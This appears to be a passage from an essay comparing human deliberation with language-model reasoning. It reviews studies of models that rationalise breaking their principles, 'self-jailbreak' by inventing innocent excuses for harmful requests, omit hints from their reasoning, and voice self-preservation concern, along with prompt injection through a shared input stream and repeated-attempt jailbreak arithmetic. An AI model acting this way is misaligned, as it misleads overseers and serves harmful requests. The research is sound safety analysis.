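Hurried students reported higher numbers in both experiments. With ample time, those who rolled three times still cheated to some extent, while those who rolled once showed no sign of cheating. This fits the proposal, but the evidence about excuses is weak because it compares two separate experiments, and a gap of 0.45 between groups of about 36 people could easily arise by chance. Earlier work also supports the idea, having found less lying with a single roll.

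The finding that time pressure increases cheating has not held up well. *Does Honesty Require Time?* reports two direct replications of the one-roll experiment, with 428 and 297 people, and time pressure did not increase cheating in either. The results were about 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect than if it had one in the first replication, and about 10 times as likely in the second.

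*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) pooled 73 results from 12,711 people in experiments that pushed some participants to rely on intuition. When the victim was abstract, relying on intuition multiplied the odds of lying by about 1.5. If 40% of people would otherwise lie, that would raise the share to about 49%. When the lie harmed a particular person, intuition had no significant effect.

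Shalvi and colleagues' account doesn't consider victims, so it would predict more cheating under time pressure whether or not the cheating hurts a particular person. But the effect of time pressure may depend a lot on who gets hurt. Taking a little extra from a research budget harms nobody in particular, so people may feel no reluctance to do it until they think about it. When the money comes from another participant, sympathy may arise as quickly as greed, and time to think could let people talk themselves out of that sympathy. Consistent with this, Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018) found that 1,297 people in a game where one player could deceive another were more honest under time pressure than when they had to wait.

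The evidence for this explanation is also mixed. The two repetitions of the dice experiment did not reproduce the effect of time pressure, even though the victim was abstract. There was roughly a 90% chance that at least one of them would have detected an effect as large as the pooled average. In *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation on 764 people, varying both the time limit and the kind of victim, and found no significant effect of time pressure on cheating.

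Experiments that limit thought in different ways also get different results. Köbis et al. (2019) mention an experiment in which people lied less for their own profit while doing a demanding memory task, which suggests that lying takes effort. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2013), in *Honesty requires time*, responded to similar evidence by stressing that their claim was about tempting situations, where people can profit by lying. But the memory experiment also used dice and money. People can also decide what to report before they roll, so a quick lie isn't necessarily impulsive.

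Telling people to take their time is therefore not a reliable way to keep them honest. The claim that excuses make cheating easier seems better supported than the claim that time pressure does, though neither is as well established as the early experiments suggested.

### When training rewards what the rules forbid

Models can also face a conflict between what earns reward and what the rules require. Reinforcement learning can reward behaviour that the developers never meant to encourage. If users give high ratings to flattery, for example, training on those ratings will teach the model to flatter. If the developers then add an instruction to be frank, the model's trained habit will conflict with that instruction.

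Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, deliberately created such conflicts in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. They trained five versions and rewarded one for complying with harmful requests. The other four gave advice on choices. One was rewarded for recommending the safe option, one the risky option, one the immediate payoff and one the later payoff. Each version had to write out its reasoning before answering, but the researchers did not reward any particular kind of reasoning.

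Over ten rounds of training, the researchers tested each version on about 60 new cases, using a prompt that listed principles contradicting its training. As training went on, all five models followed the principles less, and their reasoning increasingly contained arguments that the forbidden answer was consistent with them. One model wrote that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism. Another, told to favour long-term benefit, took the immediate payoff and wrote that it might not need the larger one in a year.

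Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term psychologists use for how people defend their politics. To measure it, they gave the principles, the request and the chain of thought to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The average score rose over training across the five settings. To check the model's scoring, one of the researchers scored 50 examples from one setting. The researcher's score matched the model's on 27 of them and was within one point on 46.

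That agreement shows that the scale is usable, but not that it measures only the quality of reasoning. The judge had the principles, and the reasoning usually indicated what the answer would be, so high scores may partly reflect the coming violation. The scores rose roughly in step with violations, but they would have done so whether the judge was scoring the reasoning or the violation. A better check would include honest violations, where the model's reasoning states that it is ignoring a principle, and test whether they get low scores.

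The prompt may also have encouraged excuses. In four of the settings, Howe and Carroll had the model give its preferred answer before going through the principles one by one. When they just told the model to follow the principles, it did so more often. Motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly. They ran each experiment once, on one small model, with training data that all conflicted with the principles. They doubt that a leading developer would train on such data, and don't know what would happen if only 5% of it conflicted.

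### Models that talk themselves out of refusing

Training can lead models to make excuses for bad behaviour even when it doesn't reward that behaviour. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied models that developers had trained on harmless material to reason about mathematics, science or code. The models complied with fewer than 5% of 313 clearly harmful requests before this training and 60% to 95% afterwards.

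In 20% to 60% of the successful cases, the model made up an innocent explanation for the user's request. When asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Others decided that a question was hypothetical, or meant for a story or research. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because nobody was trying to trick the model.

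In more than 85% of these cases, the model's chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. The second result is weaker evidence because all of the requests were harmful. But the chains of thought suggest that the models often failed to act on what they had recognised.

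The excuses seem to have contributed to the decision. Yong and Bach measured patterns inside one model that correspond to its readiness to comply and to how harmful it perceives a request to be. After an excuse, readiness rose and perceived harm fell. When they made the model write a different sentence in place of the excuse, neither measure changed much.

Adding just 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training material brought refusals of harmful requests above 95% without making the model worse at maths or science, though it may also have become stricter with harmless requests. About 37% of its safe answers still had an excuse somewhere in the reasoning, but the model acted on such excuses less often than before. In training like this, as in deliberative alignment, it matters whether the model learns to follow the rule even when its reasoning contains an excuse for breaking it.

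### Whether the reasoning reports the real cause

A model's chain of thought may leave out what decided its answer. Researchers often test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that a certain option is correct. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) reports that in earlier tests, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed to mention the hint and instead gave reasons for the option as if they had arrived at it on their own.

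Explanations that models give after answering are no more reliable. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers let random sampling determine a model's choice and then asked the model about it. Its explanation supported whichever option it had picked, much as Evans and Wason's participants found reasons for whichever solution they had received. But when the researchers gave the model both a choice and a reason in advance, it reported that reason correctly.

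Choice blindness also has a counterpart in models. Wu had 15 models choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the false statement, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models did much better than people, but they still had both answers and their own reasoning in context. When the reasoning was removed, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false statements rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still rejected nearly all of them. Most models gave in about nine times in ten when openly pressed to change their answers, even though they could usually identify which answer they had chosen.

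A model may also register that something is wrong without mentioning it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers replaced a word in the output of 19 models. The models remarked on the odd word in 1% to 46% of cases, but internal measures of surprise rose in all 19. Wu's participants who described swaps only later may also have registered them at the time.

Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for such internal traces of rationalisation. They gave three small models questions from four collections, with and without hints, and recorded the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They then trained probes, small programs that make predictions from the activations, to identify cases where the model gave the hinted answer but would have answered differently without the hint. They excluded responses that openly mentioned an expert's suggestion or a hint hidden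 in the question's formatting.

Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes could partly predict whether it would switch to the hinted answer. Given one case where it would switch and one where it wouldn't, they ranked the first higher 65% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the hint, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also compared the probes with another model, GPT-5-nano, which read the full chain of thought. This task was harder because the probes had to distinguish answers that depended on the hint from answers that merely agreed with it. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, and probes applied at the end did better.

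In one model, a probe identified the hinted option almost perfectly at the start of the reasoning and again near the end, but barely better than chance in the middle. The model seems to have returned to the hint as it approached its answer.

A model that finds a question difficult is more likely to follow a hint, so the probe's early predictions could succeed partly by detecting uncertainty. The probe is right 65% to 82% of the time, which also leaves room for the reasoning to change the outcome. The early predictions therefore don't establish that the outcome was already settled and the reasoning was just for show.

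Following a hint can be rational, since a sensible person who is unsure of an answer will take an expert's recommendation into account. The fault is in not mentioning the expert when explaining the answer.

How well a model's written reasoning reflects the cause of its answer probably depends on the task. The models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and followed them most often on common-sense questions. Mirtaheri and Belkin also cite work suggesting that models sometimes work out arithmetic answers step by step. A model that needs intermediate results to reach an answer can't easily replace them with a made-up justification, but it can comply with or refuse a request without writing any reasoning.

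Howe and Carroll point out that a model might also accurately report reasoning that was biased towards one conclusion from the start. The hint experiments test whether the model leaves out a cause of its answer, while theirs test whether it twists the principles, so a model could pass either test and fail the other.

### What excuses are for and who sees through them

Excuses seem to protect people's reputation with others, as Mercier and Sperber's theory implies, or their self-image, as Shalvi and colleagues suggest. A student who reports the second roll gets the money and can still feel honest. None of the experiments shows that a model needs to think well of itself, and Howe and Carroll's models were not rewarded for their excuses. They may have written them because the prompt made them discuss the principles, and a discussion that ends in breaking the principles reads more naturally if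 the model somehow reconciles its choice with them.

It is also easier to tell in people than in models when an excuse came too late to affect the decision. The reasons people gave for the swapped faces can't have caused the original choice, because they had already made it. A model's written reasoning always comes before its answer, whether or not the model was already leaning towards that answer. In the hint experiments, the conclusion often seems to have been at least partly settled before the model wrote its reasoning. More reasoning would waste effort there, but it would do harm in self-jailbreaking, where the excuse helped cause the decision.

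People are better judges of excuses they don't agree with, so it should help to consult someone who has nothing to gain from the act. This may be difficult, since people can choose whom they ask and what they tell them. Models may also be less likely to stick to answers that aren't presented as their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to keep an earlier answer when it was shown as the model's own, but not when it was attributed to another model. This shows that the model was less fixed on the answer, not necessarily that it judged the answer better, whereas Trouche and colleagues did show better judgement in people.

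A model's or person's excuses can also mislead an outside reviewer. Howe and Carroll's results imply that reading a model's reasoning may not always help overseers spot violations, because a weak reviewer who would have objected to the answer alone may accept a persuasive excuse. A friend who hears only someone's reasons for keeping the extra change could be misled in the same way. It may be safer to ask reviewers whether the act breaks the rule before showing them the reasons.

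## Where the comparison between people and models fails

People do worse at some tasks when they think about them, so these tasks can test how far the comparison with models holds. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave models six such tasks, with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning also made the models worse at three of the tasks: learning the hidden rules of an artificial grammar from examples, recognising faces, and learning to sort items by a rule that has exceptions. The largest drop was 36.3 percentage points, but it came from comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o, which differ in more than reasoning.

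On the other three tasks, reasoning sometimes helped the models, sometimes harmed them and sometimes made no difference. To explain this, Liu and colleagues argue that a finding about people should carry over to models only if models share the limitation behind it. For example, people comparing several flats on a long list of features can lose track of the features while deliberating, but a model can look back at the whole list.

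*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar comparison on newer models. When someone says "some boys play", listeners usually conclude that not all of them do. In some experiments, people draw this conclusion less often under time pressure or a memory load, which suggests that it takes effort, though psychologists dispute this. With full thinking, 30 of 40 open models drew this conclusion, or the similar one that "or" means "not both", less often, and four did so more often. If a chain of thought worked like human effort, more of it should have made models draw the conclusion more often.

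The result also depended on the amount of thinking. Qwen3-8B took "some" to imply "not all" 37.2 points more often with 128 tokens of reasoning than with none, but 21.8 points less often with 1,024 tokens than with none. A researcher who tested only one of these budgets could have reported that the model resembled people or that it didn't, depending on the budget. Neither reading of "some" is a mistake, so this difference from people isn't evidence of harm.

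### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

The survey by Hu and colleagues describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises as a model reasons for longer, then falls. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) used tasks designed to produce the fall. One task told a model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and longer reasoning did not lower accuracy in this way on standard arithmetic tests.

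The chains of thought suggested that the models were trying to use everything in the prompt. This matters for manipulation because an attacker can choose what irrelevant material to include.

DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell much further, from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but this is weaker evidence. Gema and colleagues got those figures by ranking several answers to the same question by length. Confusion may have caused both the long reasoning and the wrong answers. R1's accuracy also did not fall like this when they varied how much reasoning they asked for.

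Longer reasoning can also hurt when a model has to work out what other people believe, a skill that should help in spotting deception. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that o3's accuracy on the hardest of three such tests fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. Effort made little difference on the other two. But they capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of the cap, so some of the failures may just be answers that were cut off.

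Results for newer models are mixed. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) asked models questions such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Thinking raised overall accuracy by about 3 points in both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but lowered it by 20 and 26.7 points in their worst categories. Each category has only five questions, so a few answers can cause a large drop. The paper reports ten runs per question, but its total of 300 responses per model implies three. With three runs, a drop of 26.7 points is four answers out of 15.

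*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested two models on an official law school admission test of 77 questions, and thinking never turned a right answer into a wrong one in either model. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) found that thinking had almost no effect in either direction when models had to choose between ways of continuing a long project. Going from the lowest to the highest effort lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 0.2 points and raised GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2. Like someone rereading a headline they can't verify, the models couldn't check their choices, because the evidence that would settle them appeared only in later work.

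Researchers have reached different estimates of how often a model reasons its way out of a right answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every step of their reasoning and found that stopping each model at its first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) did a similar calculation for two models on maths problems and found possible gains of only 1.8 and 2.5 points.

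Lucky guesses may explain part of the gap. A model that guessed afresh among four options at ten different points would be right at least once 94% of the time, and this method would count every such hit as an answer the model had and then lost. Caldarella and colleagues reply that the problem was worse on questions without options (24% compared with 11%), where lucky guesses are harder. The models they tested also had to interpret pictures, so they had more to misread on a second look.

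Zhou and colleagues also show how accuracy can seem to fall when no answer gets worse. Suppose a model works on 100 problems, and after 1,000 tokens on each it would answer 70 correctly, including all 50 easy ones. It finishes the easy ones there and continues with the other 50. After 2,000 tokens, it would answer 25 of those correctly, up from 20. Accuracy among unfinished problems has still dropped from 70% to 50%, because the easy ones are no longer counted.

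In one model, accuracy on unfinished problems was 4.4 points lower at 4,096 tokens than at 2,048, even though accuracy on the problems still unfinished at 4,096 had risen by 20 points. Zhou and colleagues had a small model continue four times from each of 379 places where it already had the right answer, and its accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average. So overthinking occurs, but falling accuracy curves exaggerate it, at least for small models doing maths.

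### Whether a chain of thought is slow thinking

AI researchers borrowed the terms "System 1" and "System 2" before reasoning models existed. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) gave models puzzles like those in the CRT and argued that a chain of thought serves as a System 2 process, because it helped the models avoid tempting wrong answers. But ChatGPT models solved most of the puzzles even when told to give only a short answer.

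*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also calls step-by-step answering slow thinking, but adds that models are far from human. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) makes the comparison in reverse, modeling human deliberation as producing a long chain of thought. On this view, deliberation is a learned habit and not a separate system, and people answer "5 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem if they continue the chain for longer than it takes to say "10 cents".

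The main evidence for the comparison is about how long problems take. Researchers led by Evelina Fedorenko at MIT reported in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* that a model wrote longer reasoning on the problems that took people longer. According to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), the correlation between reasoning length and human time averaged 0.57 across problems of the same kind and reached 0.97 across seven kinds of problem. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) extended the finding to choosing the best explanation for a set of facts, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on tasks with made-up words.

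Hu and Wang also describe the dispute that followed. Vankov and colleagues pointed out that a model wrote lengthy reasoning even for 2 + 2. Dujmović compared models and people to cars and birds, whose performance could correlate even though they work differently. The MIT group replied that they were claiming that people and models respond similarly to the demands of a problem, not that they take the same steps to solve it.

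Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to calling a model's reasoning text "thinking". They trained models on mazes paired with records of how a search program had solved them. Models trained on records from the wrong mazes solved new mazes about as well as models trained on the correct records. If the text can be nonsense without harming the answer, it isn't a series of steps that leads to the answer. They also found that showing people a model's reasoning made them more likely to accept its wrong answers.

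However, the maze models were trained on nonsense, so their results don't show that the content is irrelevant in models trained on sensible text. In the self-jailbreaking experiments, replacing a model's excuse with another sentence changed its readiness to comply.

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) defends "System 2 Thinking" as a useful umbrella term, much like "learning", while granting that human thinking goes far deeper. The term seems harmless as long as nobody bases predictions on it, because two processes can both take longer on hard arithmetic and still differ in which lies they detect.

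### Long reasoning and short deadlines

The length of a model's reasoning is a poor measure of how hard it is working on a problem. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models easy questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre rod is. Qwen3-8B averaged 1,588 tokens of reasoning on these questions and got 98.1% right, compared with 95.9% with thinking turned off. On hard problems, thinking raised its accuracy from 14.0% to 47.7%. Kambhampati and colleagues' maze models often wrote extremely long solutions for mazes with no walls.

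The warning sign of a wrong answer can be a quick response in people but a long one in models. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same problems and found that people spent less time when they got a problem wrong, while models wrote more.

Experimenters also can't be sure that a higher effort setting makes a model reason more. Hu and Wang found that raising the setting on two OpenAI models barely changed how much they wrote, and made no real difference on arithmetic. They describe the setting as a ceiling on reasoning that the model may not reach. An experiment that finds no benefit from "high effort" may therefore not have produced any extra reasoning.

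Cutting a model's thinking budget also differs from giving a person a deadline, because a scammer's deadline can frighten the victim as well as take away time, while a smaller budget only removes text. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had models skip their reasoning and make several attempts at mathematical proofs, which a program then checked. On one collection, the models solved 36.4% of the problems this way, compared with 34.8% for a single attempt with full reasoning, and used about a quarter as many tokens. The checker contributed to this result, but the models' performance plainly didn't collapse without their reasoning.

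An urgent message can still sway a model, because models learn from human writing how people respond to emergencies. But the urgency would influence the model through the message's content, and a model with a large token budget could still reason about the message for as long as usual.

Time is a poor measure of effort in people too, yet experiments that impose deadlines on them are still informative. Experiments that vary a model's reasoning budget can also be informative, if the researchers check that the amount of reasoning really changed. The results for people and models can then be compared, but this does not justify assuming that ten extra seconds change a person's thinking in the way that a thousand extra tokens change a model's reasoning.

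### Different people and different motives

People with high CRT scores may owe part of their advantage to knowledge or carefulness, and switching on a model's reasoning supplies neither.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gives an example of a weakness that thinking doesn't correct. Three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B trusted sources about equally whether the sources cited specious or plausible numbers. They did this with thinking on and off, so the mistake was there before they began to reason.

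Psychologists could reply that this objection rules out the CRT correlations but leaves the broader comparison intact. Experiments that impose deadlines are much closer to turning a model's reasoning on or off. Deliberation helped less in those experiments than the correlations might suggest, so we should expect modest gains from turning on a model's reasoning.

A manipulator can exploit different things in a model than in a person, because a model's leanings come from training rather than from interests and loyalties. A scammer can offer a lonely person company or threaten them with arrest, but someone attacking a model has to appeal to whatever its training rewarded, such as being helpful.

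The remedies for people and models also differ. Paying people for accuracy can make them reflect more, but there is no obvious way to pay a model. A developer can, however, retrain a model and so change the leanings of every copy at once, which nobody can do with the members of a political party.

Some results make models look as if they had interests of their own. Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own preservation when it reasoned longer about questions on the subject. This may reflect a stable preference, or the model may be developing a theme common in human writing about AI.

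To prevent a model from finding reasons for a conclusion it already favours, we need to know what keeps that conclusion in place, so the source of the motive matters. Someone could still defend the comparison by saying that the source doesn't matter, because a model that was trained to favour a conclusion and then finds reasons for it goes wrong in the same way as a partisan. This is a good argument about how the failure looks, and the models that made excuses for breaking their principles support it.

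### Walking away, asking a friend and remembering

Much of what protects people from scams doesn't depend on careful analysis of the offer. They throw the letter away, ring the bank, or remember that a cousin fell for the same thing. A model on its own can do little of this. It has to process a message before it can refuse it, and it can't ask anyone else unless its developers have given it a way to do so. It may also start each conversation with no record of the last one, so it won't recognise a trick that failed a minute ago, while the attacker remembers how it failed.

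People also go on thinking after the conversation ends. Someone who has promised to send money may later realise that the caller never gave a name. A reasoning model deliberates when someone queries it, as *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) points out, and does nothing between queries.

If careful thinking seems to protect people in daily life, that is partly because of what it leads them to do. When a woman pauses over a strange email and then phones her son, the call protects her. A model that reasons for 5,000 tokens but can't consult anyone lacks that protection.

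Developers can add defenses that a model lacks on its own. A separate filter can discard suspicious messages before the model sees them, much as people do with junk mail. A search tool or a second model can provide a second opinion, as a friend might. Some products keep notes from earlier conversations, and developers can train the next version on attacks that worked. With these additions, the fairest comparison may be between a person and the whole system, including the model.

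These additions have their own weaknesses. A model has to decide to use a search tool, and when it does, the tool brings in more text that a stranger may have written. An attacker who gets a false note into a model's memory can mislead it long after the conversation ends. A second model that shares the first one's training may also share its blind spots.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens. The developer's rules come first, then perhaps a user's request, then a web page or email the user wants summarised. Special markers show where each part begins, but the model must learn in training to treat the parts differently. Nothing in the way it processes text prevents it from treating a sentence in the email as an instruction.

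People rarely have this much trouble telling where an instruction came from. Someone who reads "now transfer £500" in a letter may obey, but they know the letter came through the door, and they won't mistake the sentence for their own intention or a note from their boss. A model has to infer the source of an instruction from the same stream of text that contains the attack, and the attacker can imitate the boss or the markers that show where text came from.

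The model's own reasoning is also in the stream. Zhou and colleagues interrupted a small model at 90 points where it had the right answer to a maths problem and inserted a sentence into its reasoning that claimed an earlier error and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could continue reasoning, almost the same as without the false sentence (94.4%).

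This is good evidence that further reasoning can undo a planted thought, though it helped that the model could check the claim by redoing the sum. If an inserted sentence said that the user had already approved a payment, the model might find nothing else in the stream to check it against.

People mix up their sources too, which is the best reason to think this difference is one of degree. They come to believe a claim because it feels familiar, forgetting that they read it in an advertisement, and they defend opinions that an experimenter has swapped for their own. Models can also learn to respect the boundary between instructions and other text. In the planted-instruction experiments, more reasoning often helped them do this when the rule was clear.

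People usually lose track of where an idea came from only after time, repetition or sleight of hand, but an attacker can put a false instruction into a model's input with a single web page. Designers can limit the harm if the model is fooled, however well it reasons, for example by having it ask the user before it sends money.

### One success in a hundred tries

Psychologists usually report averages, and an average improvement can be very valuable. If a scammer emails 10,000 people once each, and advice to stop and think cuts the share who fall for the scam from 5% to 1%, there will be about 100 victims instead of 500.

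Now suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts on one model, and reasoning has cut the chance of success per attempt by the same amount. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the chance of a single failure multiplied by itself 100 times. With a success rate of p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1%, for example, all 100 attempts fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one works.

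| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 14 |
| 1% | 63% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 693 |

Cutting the success rate from 5% to 1% reduces the email scammer's victims by four fifths, but the persistent attacker will still probably succeed at least once. Even at 0.1%, someone who can automate 10,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed. A single success does little damage if it produces a rude poem, but an attacker who wants weapon instructions may need only one working set. He can then share both the instructions and the prompt that produced them, and the prompt may work on every copy of the model.

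This arithmetic applies to people as well. Someone who receives 100 phishing emails over several years, with a 1% chance of falling for each, also has a 63% chance of falling for at least one. Psychologists rarely follow people long enough to see it. But a person may become warier after a near miss, and one person's mistake doesn't give the scammer access to everyone else's bank account.

Attempts on a real model aren't independent, so the true risk can be lower or higher than the table's figures. If one of 100 prompts always works and the others never do, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success, but one who sends each prompt once is certain to succeed.

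Models tend to repeat their successes and failures on the same question. In Tang's test, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking was right 80.3% of the time. If every question had carried that same chance in each of three independent runs, the model would have been right all three times on about 52% of the questions. It was right all three times on 74%. Zhou and colleagues found similar clustering when they had a model work through 367 maths problems eight times each. Ten problems accounted for 40% of the cases in which the model had the right answer early on and then lost it.

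Neither test involved an attacker, but clustering of this kind should lead attackers to vary a failed prompt rather than resend it. Attackers also learn from refusals, which raises their chances on later attempts. But a company that notices the attempts can close the account or train the model against them. To find out how well a model would resist attack, testers need to let attackers adapt, and report how many attempts the attackers needed as well as their average success rate.
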